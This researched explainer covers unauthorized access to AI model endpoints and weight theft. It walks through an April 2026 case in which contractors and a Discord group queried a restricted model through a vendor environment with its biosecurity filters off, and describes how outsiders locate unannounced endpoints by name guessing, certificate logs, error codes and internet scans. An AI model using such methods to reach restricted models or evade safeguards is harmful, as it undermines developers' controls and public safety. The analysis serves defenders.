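# Unauthorized access to AI model endpoints and theft of model weights

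## What is a model endpoint, and what lies behind it?

The companies that build the most capable AI models usually keep them on servers rather than giving users copies. A user's program sends requests to the model over a network and receives answers. The network address that accepts these requests is called an *endpoint*. The model behind it consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called *weights*, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the company. "Unauthorized access to a model" can therefore mean anything from sending requests to an endpoint without permission to stealing the weights.

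Developers produce the weights by training the model, which means running a huge quantity of text through it and adjusting these numbers little by little to improve its predictions. RAND (2024), an American research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A set that size takes up terabytes of storage.

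*Inference is the process of producing an answer. The server splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words, about four tokens for every three words) and runs them through a long series of multiplications with the weights to get a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The multiplications need the actual values of the weights. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not mature enough for work on this scale, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, so some machine has to hold the weights unencrypted for as long as the model is in service.

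### The path of a request

When a programmer's software sends Claude a question, it first creates a message containing the question, the name of the model to use and an *API key*, a secret string that proves which account the request comes from. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands two programs use to communicate.) The software then encrypts the message and sends it to the endpoint.

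The message first reaches a *gateway*. According to *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems*, published by the US standards agency NIST (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), a gateway matches each request to the right endpoint, applies that endpoint's rules, such as identity checks and rate limits, and routes the request to a machine that can do the work. Many separate services may sit behind what looks like one interface from outside.

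The gateway's *authentication* check establishes who is making a request, and its *authorization* check establishes whether that caller may do what the request asks. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend performing both checks twice, once for the program that sends the request and once for the person or account it acts for. They say authorization can fail because the check is missing, because it tests the wrong identity, permission or resource, or because correctly granted access still exposes privileged information inside the resource. As an example of a missing check, if nobody configured the gateway to check whether a key covers the requested model, a customer with a genuine key for a company's public models could pass authentication and use an unreleased one.

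Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* sketches a design in which two more machines process the request. An API server reads the prompt, turns it into tokens and runs most of the request's logic. An *inference server* then runs the model on specialized chips to generate the answer. In practice there are many inference servers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company's models are too large for a single chip, so it splits them across tens of chips or more, and it spreads traffic over pools of servers. The routing is "sticky", meaning that a follow-up message will probably go to the server that handled the previous one.

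Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a safety filter with two stages. A probe that uses little compute checks every exchange by reading the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. When the probe flags something, a more powerful classifier examines the prompt and the answer together. The probe has to run alongside the model to read its activations, so whoever controls how the inference servers run can decide whether the filter runs.

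The answer goes back through the API server and reaches the programmer as text. Prompts and answers are in readable form on both kinds of server, but Anthropic sends weights only to the inference server, and no step in the path puts them into a reply. Size is a further obstacle, because the weights are hundreds of millions of times larger than a reply of several hundred words, which takes up a few kilobytes.

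### Where the copies sit, and who can change the servers

Users never receive the weights, but the developer still has more than one copy to guard. RAND lists five environments where a model needs protection: training, research, deployment for the company's own staff, the public API, and installations that a separate organization runs on its own premises. Each may hold several copies. These include files in cloud storage, ideally encrypted, and decrypted weights in the memory of the machines that serve the model. There may also be backups, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup can defeat the protections used elsewhere. An unencrypted copy also normally exists at the end of training, before the model is prepared for service.

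In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on protecting AI data centers, said weights were "sometimes" on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected developers to scale this back. The copies are also not all identical. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at various points during training, and it has a "helpful only" version with no safeguards, which its evaluators use to measure what the model can do unrestrained. RAND treats gathering the copies into a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other protections, which makes sense because a company can hardly monitor copies it has lost track of.

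Developers also offer models through cloud partners, which run them on machines the developer does not operate. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, resells models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, after a developer delivers a model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software into accounts that AWS owns and operates, one per developer in each region. The developer cannot access those accounts, the Bedrock logs or the customers' prompts. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means that a developer asked about misuse on Bedrock must rely on AWS for much of the evidence.

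Everything on the path of a request belongs to the *data plane*, the part of a system that does its main work. The *control plane* creates, configures and updates the machines. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces the terms to routers, where the data plane moves packets according to rules and the control plane supplies those rules. In a model service, the control plane determines which version of the model each server loads, which requests go to which pool and which filters are on.

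Anthropic's postmortem of accidental faults shows how much request routing and server configuration can affect a model's behavior. On August 5, 2025, a routing fault began sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming, much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made this worse, and in the worst hour 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. A separate misconfiguration caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in answers to some English questions. The affected customers had done nothing unusual; a few changes by the operator had altered which servers they reached and how the model behaved. An intruder with the operator's permissions could make the same kinds of changes on purpose.

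### Several doors to one model

A model's public interface is often the last means of access to open. Claude Mythos Preview had no public interface when Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, but many people could already use it. Anthropic had judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to put on general sale.

Anthropic's staff were the first to use the model. They began using an early version on February 24, six weeks before the announcement, according to the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. Outside evaluators, including government organizations, tested the model for dangerous abilities so that Anthropic could include their results in its risk assessment. Many partners had also been using it for several weeks. Under its program *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic shared the model for defensive security work with eleven launch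 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and with over 40 more organizations.

Participants reached the model through different endpoints. Anthropic listed its own API and three cloud services, including Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced the model on the day it was unveiled. The same day, Gerstenhaber (2026), a vice president at Google Cloud, announced a private preview for selected customers.

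Unauthorized users can also get to a model through vendor environments, the systems that outside contractors use to test, rate or label a developer's models. Anthropic, for example, uses workers from data-work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and deliberately attack its models. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 a group of outsiders reached Mythos Preview, partly through one member's access as an Anthropic contractor and partly by guessing where the model was located.

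An unreleased model can be reachable through several endpoints because staff need to try it, evaluators need to test it, and partners want to prepare for its release. Each group has its own accounts, its own list of permitted users and sometimes its own operator, and a mistake in any of these can give an unauthorized person access.

It also matters which endpoint an intruder reaches. Anthropic later released a single model in two configurations. Fable 5, for general use, has additional safeguards that block work in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners. In October 2026, the company added three tiers of access for security professionals, with reduced blocking. In arrangements like these, the authorization check provides much of the protection that would otherwise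 come from using a separate, weaker model.

Chandramouli and Butcher observe that most organizations' inventories of their interfaces are incomplete. Teams set up "shadow" interfaces for debugging or testing, which often bypass the usual security review, and leave "zombie" interfaces running after they have been replaced. Internal programs also often call a service directly instead of going through a gateway. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend that organizations not trust internal callers by default and check each request at the service itself.

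### Four outcomes

An intruder who has found one of these doors may end up with very different things. Four outcomes, in order of severity, cover most of the ground:

| Outcome | What the intruder gains | Can the developer revoke it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that an endpoint exists | A target, and perhaps the news that an unannounced model exists | Only in part: the developer can move or close the endpoint, but the intruder keeps the knowledge |
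| Being able to query it | The model's answers, under whatever safeguards apply at that door | Yes, for future use; answers already given are gone |
| Controlling the servers behind it | Power over routing, filters and records, sight of users' prompts, and possibly a route to the weights | Usually, if the developer finds every foothold |
| Holding a copy of the weights | The model itself, with no restrictions or monitoring | No |

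Knowing an endpoint's address is of little use if the checks behind it work, but very useful if the owner was relying on nobody finding it. Chandramouli and Butcher hold that obscurity provides no security at all, though they still advise organizations to reveal as few details of their infrastructure as possible.

Developers sell query access to their models. Anthropic charged participants who had used up their free credits $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, so an intruder is at least getting an expensive service for free. An intruder can also save the answers and train another model on them, a method called *distillation*, which passes on some of the original's abilities without its weights. The developer can end the access by canceling a key, suspending an account or shutting an endpoint, and it can do so for everyone at once. Anthropic's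 *Claude Mythos 5.2*, for example, includes an announcement that Mythos 5 had become unavailable to customers and a later one that Anthropic had restored it for a set of US organizations with the government's approval. But a developer can cut off only the access it has noticed, and canceling a credential that a whole team of contractors shares also stops their work.

How much an intruder gains depends on which servers he controls. On an API server he can read prompts and answers, but the server holds no weights. The control plane offers far more. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who steals an administrator's account at a cloud provider where the developer keeps both its encrypted weights and the service that manages the keys. He can locate the files, edit the policy on who may decrypt them, and grant himself permission, without having to break the encryption.

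Anthropic's research design aims to prevent someone who controls an inference server from obtaining the model weights. The weights are decrypted only inside a small "loader" program on an isolated machine. Hardware on that machine measures the software as it starts up and produces a signed proof of what is running, a technique called *remote attestation*. A separate server releases the decryption key only after checking this proof. An intruder who controlled the rest of the inference server would then see only encrypted weights. Anthropic called this a sketch of early research, and the design still depends on the security of the key server.

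Once someone has a copy of the weights, the developer can't stop them from using the model by canceling an access key or shutting down a server. RAND lists only two other requirements for using it: computing power, which it put at under half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024, and knowledge of the model's architecture, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. Thiergart adds that the thief can remove the safety training. The weights of a leading model have already leaked at least once, and perhaps twice by RAND's count, which cites press reports of leaks of models from Meta and the French company Mistral. RAND's five security levels, which grade how strong an attacker a developer can withstand, concern theft of the weights.

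An intruder does not have to pass through the four in order. Someone who steals a researcher's laptop or an unencrypted backup may obtain the weights without ever querying the model. A person can also query a model for months and get no closer to its weights than any paying customer.

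## What happened when outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026?

In April 2026, people used Claude Mythos Preview, a model not on general sale, without Anthropic's approval. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported such access on April 21, relying mainly on one unnamed person. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of the dangers its own models pose, also described such access on August 14. Both accounts trace the access to people who worked for outside contractors, and both concern queries to the model, not theft of its weights. They differ on how these people gained access and may describe different events.

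### Who was supposed to have access

Anthropic designed Project Glasswing to give defenders time to patch important software before models as capable as Mythos Preview became common. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) during testing, across every major operating system and web browser. It had also written working exploits, including one that chained four browser flaws together to break out of two layers of isolation. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for exploits and had them by the next morning, and an attacker could do the same.

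Anthropic chose the launch partners and about forty other organizations, gave them the model for defensive security work, and offered $100 million in usage credits, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Credits on that scale encourage heavy use, which brought results. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had used a preview of the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities by April 21. The drawback of giving access to organizations is that a list of some fifty can mean thousands of people.

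According to both accounts, the April access happened in a vendor environment, not at a Glasswing partner, so Glasswing's list was not the only one that mattered.

Fortune had already revealed the model's existence before it was announced, after a security lapse left details about it in a publicly accessible database.

### Two weeks of use

The people in Bloomberg's story belonged to a private channel on Discord, a group chat service. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the channel's members look for information about unreleased models. They use bots to search for details that AI companies have left on unsecured websites such as GitHub, where programmers store and share code.

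The source told Bloomberg that a handful of them got into Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. They used it regularly from then on, and Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, reported that they still had access when the story ran two weeks later. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026) highlighted the embarrassment in its title, since CISA is the US agency responsible for defending civilian government networks.

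The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is decent evidence that its members could get answers that day from a model they said was Mythos Preview. It doesn't show when they first got in, how they did it, or what they had asked the model for before the demonstration, so readers depend on the source for those details.

The source described the use as harmless. The members built things like simple websites and carried out no cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The source told Bloomberg that they were interested in "playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them," which Gizmodo repeated with some sarcasm. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck suggested a possible motive to SiliconANGLE (2026), comparing Anthropic's marketing of Mythos to a capture-the-flag contest,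 a hacking game in which the goal is to get in.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments," and that it had no evidence the access had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. How much a "no evidence" statement proves depends on what the company records. According to Futurism, Anthropic made a much broader statement, that it had found no evidence of unauthorized access to Mythos at all. The other coverage does not support that account, and such a denial would be hard to reconcile with what Anthropic disclosed in August.

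Anthropic also had reasons to choose its words carefully. It was suing the Department of Defense for blacklisting it as a supply chain risk, and The Next Web noted that part of its case was that it rigorously controls access to its most capable models. Jungco reported in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that the Reserve Bank of Australia was consulting other regulators about what the model might mean for the financial system. At that point outsiders did not know which vendor was involved or how far the access had gone.

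### The reported way in

Bloomberg's source was also the group's inside connection, according to passages of the article quoted by a forum user, Tymoteusz. The source had done contract work testing Anthropic models for a company, which had given them permission to use the models and the software for evaluating them. Bloomberg withheld the company's name for security reasons.

Even with this permission, the group still had to find Mythos Preview. According to Bloomberg, they made an educated guess about the model's "online location" based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. Companies tend to name things according to a pattern, so someone who has seen the names of several of a company's models can often work out the next one.

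The group reportedly learned the format from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to several leading AI developers. Although the breach was unrelated to Mythos, it exposed details of how Anthropic, a Mercor customer, labeled its models. Those details stayed useful as long as Anthropic kept the same pattern.

Mercor's own breach seems to have begun with another company's software, LiteLLM, an open-source program that lets developers send requests to many companies' models through a single interface. Tom's Hardware (2026) placed LiteLLM in the chain of breaches and, citing TechCrunch, reported an allegation that LiteLLM was breached because of fake security credentials from one of its suppliers, Delve. Delve helps companies get security certifications, so "credentials" here probably means certificates, not passwords. The allegation about Delve is the least certain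 part of this account, because a worthless certificate doesn't let an attacker in. At most, it helps explain why nobody had noticed that the security was weak.

Most headlines featured the guess, which The Next Web described as guessing the model's URL. Bloomberg's vaguer phrase, "online location," could also refer to a model name that the group typed into requests to a URL it already knew. An unguessable URL would help only if the group guessed the URL, whereas checking whether the caller had permission to use the model would have stopped the group in either case.

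In either case the guess was worth little without the contractor's access.

### What Anthropic disclosed in August

In April, Anthropic received a tip from outside the company about the incident in the August report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic then confirmed that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. (Data labelers write, rate and annotate the examples that developers use to train and test models.) The contractors used the key on models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. According to the rud.is security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the flaw was in a data collection platform.

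The route was open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable through it for about two of them. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It reported that nobody had reached model weights, customer data or its core networks. According to rud.is, the access ran through the vendor environment, not the production API that paying customers use.

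Anthropic responded quickly, taking ninety minutes after it found out about the access. By then, contractors had been able to use the model for two weeks, although Anthropic considered it too dangerous for ordinary customers. The access ended only after a tip from outside.

Anthropic discussed the incident in its chapter on chemical and biological weapons. The contractors had reached Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons, because those filters were off for all traffic on Anthropic's human feedback platforms at the time. This made their access more dangerous than a free account with the usual safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) noted that Anthropic had reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz agreed that weapons work was unlikely and was far more worried that somebody had used the model for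 distillation.

### One incident or two?

The Next Web, rud.is and thezvi all describe the incident in Anthropic's report, and none of them connects it with the Discord group. Side by side, the two accounts look like this:

| | Bloomberg, April | Anthropic, August, according to press coverage |
|---|---|---|
| People involved | A handful of members of a private Discord channel, one of them a contractor | A few contractors at data-labeling vendors |
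| Source of the access | Permission the contractor already had | An API key obtained through a flaw in a data collection platform |
| Finding the model | A guess, based on naming details from the Mercor breach | Not described |
| Duration | From April 7, and still going on April 21 | Several weeks, about two of them for Mythos Preview |
| How it came out | A member of the group showed reporters | An outside tip in April |
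| Reported limits | No evidence of spread beyond the vendor environment | No access to weights, customer data or core networks |

The two accounts could easily describe the same incident. Using the model required knowing its location and having a working credential. Bloomberg's source explained how the group found the model but was vague about the credential, which the coverage of Anthropic's report explains. That coverage leaves out how the contractors found the model. The dates also fit, since two weeks from April 7 is April 21, the day Bloomberg published, and a reporter's request for comment could count as an outside tip.

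Other details of the two accounts match less closely. Bloomberg's source already had permission to use Anthropic's models, while the contractors in Anthropic's account had to exploit a flaw to get a key. The source had evaluated models, which is not quite the same job as labeling data. Anthropic's account, as reported, involves several contractors and no Discord members from outside the vendors.

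Some of these differences may come from who was talking. A contractor who fears reprisal has good reason to say they had permission to do what the company would call exploiting a flaw. Job descriptions at these vendors are also loose, and the same person may rate answers one week and run evaluations the next.

There was probably only one incident, because otherwise two groups of contractors would have separately got the same restricted model through vendor systems in the same month. But this is an inference from overlapping details. Two incidents would be worse for Anthropic, because closing one route would not have closed the other.

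### How well the evidence supports each part

Anthropic admitted that a key was stolen, that contractors used Mythos Preview without authorization, that the exposure lasted about two weeks, and that filters were missing. These admissions are the most reliable part of the case, because a company gains little by inventing its own failures. Its claims that model weights, customer data and core networks were untouched deserve somewhat less trust, because they reflect well on the company.

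The Discord group's story depends on one person, though Bloomberg also saw documentation. That person supplied the access, so they were well placed to know what happened but also had a strong motive to make it sound harmless. They are the source for the launch-day start, the educated guess, the use of Mercor's data and the harmless use of the model to build websites. None of these claims is implausible. The two-week exposure in Anthropic's account gives the start date some indirect support if the two incidents are the same.

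Several other claims have less support. More screenshots circulated after Bloomberg's story, but Botcrawl, a website that covered them, said they might be fake. Claims about screenshots of Anthropic's internal dashboards are also unconfirmed. Such screenshots would matter a great deal if genuine, because a view of the tools that run the servers would suggest access to the control plane, while a picture of a chat with the model shows only that somebody could query it. An investigator would still need to know whether the dashboard could be used to change anything or only to view it, and whether it belonged to Anthropic or to a vendor.

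David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, went further and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum had got in, China already had too. He offered no evidence beyond that reasoning. The reasoning has some merit because a state has more resources than a chat group, but a state would also have needed a contractor's access or something equivalent.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including suspected state-sponsored hacking. Only one of them, a case of illicit distillation, involved Mythos-class models or Fable. This is only weak evidence against Lindner's claim, because the collection contains the most notable operations that Anthropic noticed, which might not include one by a careful spy who got in through a vendor.

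The case belongs on the second rung of the ladder of four outcomes because the outsiders knew where the model was and could query it. There is no reliable account of them controlling a server, changing a filter or copying weights. The filters were off because of an error by Anthropic, so their absence isn't evidence that an intruder had gained control of anything. Anthropic was able to cut off the outsiders' access.

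### Was a leak inevitable?

Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the participating companies probably had access to Mythos Preview, and that the leak "was bound to happen."

Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose that 3,000 people can use a model and that each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in. The chance that none of them does is 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so the chance of a leak is about 95%. If each person's chance is instead one in 10,000, the chance of a leak falls to about 26%, which is still high for a model that its developer considers dangerous. These numbers are only illustrative, but real groups of users can be much larger. Around 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback vendors, though nothing suggests that more than a few of them reached Mythos Preview.

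The opposing view is that the permissions were wrong, so the number of users did not matter. SiliconANGLE's coverage included the comment that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture and policies fail." On this view, Anthropic had a rule about who should use Mythos Preview, but the vendor's systems did not prevent anyone else from using it. The Next Web similarly wrote that the group had exploited a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of a vendor.

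The permissions explanation fits this case better. Lindner counted employees of Glasswing partners, and neither account involves any of them. In Anthropic's account, the contractors used models outside their assigned work, so a key limited to the models they were supposed to rate would not have let them reach Mythos Preview, however many contractors there were. Bloomberg's version is less clear because nobody has published exactly what the source's permission covered. If it included Mythos Preview, the vendor or Anthropic had granted too much access, and the source had also shared access meant for one person.

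Lindner's argument still holds for people who are entitled to use a model. No permission check stops an approved engineer from letting a friend use the engineer's laptop. Tighter permissions reduce how many people could leak a model and limit what each of them could leak, but they don't eliminate the risk. Lindner's own advice, to limit who has access to the most vital systems, is close to the permissions view.

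Security advisers made more specific recommendations within days. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Summer Fowler, an adviser at the research firm, urged companies to treat every outside testing or hosting arrangement like privileged access to their main systems. Fowler wanted companies to limit each vendor's access to what it needed, use credentials that expire quickly, and log which model each person used and why. IANS also told companies to treat a "preview" as being as critical as a finished product, and to review contractors' access and remove it properly when they leave.

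Each of these measures would have worked against a different part of the April access. Isolating the vendors would have kept Mythos Preview out of reach of people hired to rate other models. A key that expired after a day would have forced the contractors to exploit the flaw repeatedly over the two weeks, risking detection each time. Anthropic evidently kept logs, because it reviewed them afterward, but it seems to have lacked an automatic comparison of each contractor's assigned work with the model their key was calling, which could have raised an alarm on the first day.

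## How do outsiders find an endpoint that was never announced?

Even an unannounced endpoint has an address, which staff, contractors and software must keep somewhere in order to use it. An outsider usually has to find both the server and the name of the model, because one server may offer many models. The server has a readable *host name* (such as "api.example.com") and a numeric IP address, and the domain name system, the internet's public directory, translates one into the other. Someone who already uses a developer's public endpoint may need only the model's name, as the Discord group perhaps did with Mythos Preview.

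### Where the clues come from

Engineers name servers and models by a pattern so that scripts and colleagues can find them, and outsiders can search for the same pattern. In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, the security engineer Marr collected host names beginning with generic labels such as "ai" and "llm", along with names typical of popular AI tools. This produced just over two million hosts, with about a million services running on them. One known pattern for model names can likewise lead outsiders to several models. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use "a slew of" other unreleased Anthropic models, though the source's contractor permissions may explain some of that access.

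Marr took the names from public certificate logs. A website needs a certificate to prove its identity to browsers. In 2011, intruders issued fraudulent certificates in the name of DigiNotar, a Dutch company that browsers trusted. Google then introduced Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can search for improperly issued certificates. As a side effect, a developer who gets an ordinary certificate for a new host also publishes the host's name.

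Strangers read these certificate logs continuously. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, described a test from August 2023 in which a researcher requested a certificate for a new host. The log entry appeared within seconds, and requests from strangers reached the server almost immediately afterward. For *Uninvited Guests*, Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis created certificates for new names and recorded the bots that visited. The study's *Artifact Appendix* reports over 1.5 million requests from 31,898 IP addresses. Logged names also help outsiders guess unlogged ones. For *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications* (2018), researchers built new host names from parts of logged ones and checked whether they existed in the domain name system, which anyone can query.

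Outsiders can also find endpoints through client software. An app has to contain the address of the server it talks to, and a website sends its code to every visitor's browser. In 2018, Apple revealed upcoming iPhone names through a sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*). In late 2025, Apple also shipped its redesigned App Store site with debugging files that made the code readable to anyone. Programmers leave similar details in code they publish on GitHub. A breach at a supplier such as Mercor can also expose the real names, because suppliers need them to do their work.

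Nolan's main story is about the lapse that revealed Mythos Preview before its announcement, and it shows how easily a company can assume that unpublished files are protected. The system behind Anthropic's website held close to 3,000 files that the company had never published on its news or research pages. The system made every upload public unless somebody marked it private, and anyone who knew how to request files could get them without logging in. Anthropic blamed human error.

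Once an outsider has a candidate name, the server's error messages may confirm it. Web servers return code 401 when the caller has not proved who they are, 403 when the caller is not allowed to have what they asked for, and 404 when it does not exist. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports receiving all three codes in response to requests sent to samples of public AI services. If a server returns 404 for an invented model name and 403 for a real but forbidden one, the 403 confirms that the model exists. The distinction helps honest programmers find out whether they mistyped a name or lack permission. An anonymous caller learns nothing from it if the gateway rejects them before checking the model name, so the leak mostly helps people who already hold a valid credential, such as contractors.

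### How many guesses it takes

Suppose an outsider knows a product's name and expects the full model name to add one of 50 plausible suffixes and one of 100 plausible dates. That makes 5,000 candidates, which a program making ten guesses a second can try in a little over eight minutes. If a leaked naming format cuts the suffixes to two and a news report narrows the date to ten days, 20 candidates remain, few enough for a person to type by hand.

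A random 128-bit identifier has 2^128 possible values. At a billion guesses a second, finding it would take about 5 × 10^21 years on average, hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe. Knowing the names of the developer's earlier endpoints doesn't help, because a random name follows no pattern.

A random string protects the name only from people who have to guess it. If the developer makes the string part of a host name and gets an ordinary certificate, it appears in a public log within seconds. Placing the string later in the address keeps it out of that log, but the developer's servers and monitoring tools still write full addresses into their own logs. A contractor's browser also keeps the address in its history, may copy that history to a home computer, and displays the address at the top of the window, where a screenshot can capture it.

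A secret address is much weaker protection than an API key, even though both are long random strings, because people and software handle them differently. Browsers and logging tools don't treat addresses as secrets, while well-run systems mask keys. A developer can also give each contractor a separate key and cancel one without affecting the others. Everyone shares the same address, so a leaked copy doesn't reveal who leaked it, and changing it interrupts everyone's work.

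### Is there any point in hiding the address?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By the same principle, someone who knows an endpoint's exact address and model name should still get nothing from it without permission. Chandramouli and Butcher follow this tradition in holding that obscurity provides no security at all.

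The argument for hiding an address anyway is that it takes little effort, slows attackers down and makes them easier to detect. Someone trying 5,000 possible names may send thousands of requests for models that don't exist, which ordinary customers rarely do.

Moving a server to an unusual *port*, the numbered channel on which a program listens for connections, can hide it from a quick search but not from a thorough one. Some evidence for this comes from servers running Ollama, a popular free program for hosting models on one's own machine. Cisco searched for AI servers on their usual ports in September 2025 and said that it would probably miss servers on other ports. In the same month, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reported on scans of all 65,535 ports, which found more than a quarter of the Ollama servers on unusual ones. Censys suspected that some owners had chosen these ports to hide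 their servers.

A developer can detect a search for a hidden endpoint only when outsiders guess at addresses, and even then twenty guesses can pass for typing errors. Reading a certificate log, a GitHub page or a supplier's stolen files sends nothing to the developer's servers. Hiding an address is worth doing as an extra precaution, but a developer who relies on it has no good way to know when someone has found the address.

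### What internet-wide scans have found

Outsiders can find an endpoint without any clues by scanning every address in IPv4, the older and still common format for IP addresses. It allows about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for companies to try them all and publish searchable indexes of those that respond. A random host name doesn't hide an endpoint, because the scanner connects by IP address. Hou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, found 320,102 public AI services in one such index, and more than 210,000 of them had no domain name. A scan can find a developer's gateway, but it can't list the models behind it if the gateway requires credentials first.

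Most of the counts concern Ollama. It accepts requests only from the machine it runs on until the owner changes a single setting, according to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys. Ollama also ships without authentication, as LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) points out, so changing that setting can open a model to the whole internet.

| Source | Date | Method | Ollama servers found | Answered a test prompt |
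|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 20, 2025 | Search of the FOFA index | 155,423 | Not comparable |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Search of the Shodan index, usual port | 1,139 | 214 |
| Censys | September 2025 | One-day snapshot, every port | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys | About 1,500 |
| SentinelLABS | Published January 2026 | Repeated scans over 293 days | 175,108 | Not reported |
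| Marr | Early 2026 | Certificate logs and common names | Over 5,200 | 1,652 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Continuous scanning | 12,269 without authentication | Not reported |

The totals differ so much mainly because they measure different things. SentinelLABS counted every host it saw in almost ten months, but 36% of them appeared only once, and a persistent core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Decoys also inflate the numbers. Censys halved its count after noticing that over 70% of the Ollama hosts on one Amazon network ran 49 or more services each, which real users' machines seldom do. The count by Hou and colleagues includes 88,257 AI services hosted on Amazon, so it may also include many decoys.

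The search tools are also improving. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, the newsletter insecurestack repeated Cisco's query in April 2026 and got more than 25,000 results, an increase it attributed partly to better indexing. A reasonable estimate is that 10,000 to 25,000 Ollama servers are open to the internet on a given day, and well over 100,000 at some point in a year.

It is harder to say whether owners are getting more careless, because the two figures cover different groups of servers. Marr called the 31% of servers that answered a "Hello" an upward trend from the 18% in Cisco's study. But Marr sent the greeting only to servers that listed a model, while Cisco's 18.8% is a share of all the servers it found. Most of those had no model loaded, so they couldn't answer even though they were open.

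There is less evidence on vLLM, a program for serving many users at high speed. Hou and colleagues counted 6,077 vLLM services. In the 2025 version of their study, only 10 of the 362 they sampled responded without authentication, compared with 309 of 384 for Ollama. The 2026 version reports much lower response rates for Ollama, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The exposed servers are mostly hobby and company installations. Of the hosts SentinelLABS found, 56% were on telecom networks of the kind that serve homes, and the most common models came from the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families, whose weights anyone can download. In Censys's data, about 87% of the running models took up 10 gigabytes or less, whereas a leading developer's model takes up terabytes. The scans show how common it is to leave a model server open, but they provide little evidence about leading developers, whose internal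 servers probably wouldn't match the software signatures these searches look for.

The scans did find one route to the leading developers' models, through relays on open servers. Marr found 518 models on these servers that passed queries to well-known commercial ones, so a stranger could query a paid model at the server owner's expense. People search for such relays deliberately. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy servers, watched two IP addresses test more than 73 models in 80,469 sessions over eleven days, starting on December 28, 2025. The model names they tried covered every major family, including Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini. GreyNoise concluded that a professional was building a list of targets.

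Outsiders also find decoy servers that nobody has announced. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four unadvertised imitation Ollama servers from June 29 to September 20, 2026, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. In 84 days the servers recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. About 79% of the interactions only checked which models or software version the server had, and some came from legitimate research scanners. Fewer than half of the addresses ever requested the server's front page. Elzer and colleagues suggest that the visitors may have picked their targets from a public index beforehand.

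### Defences

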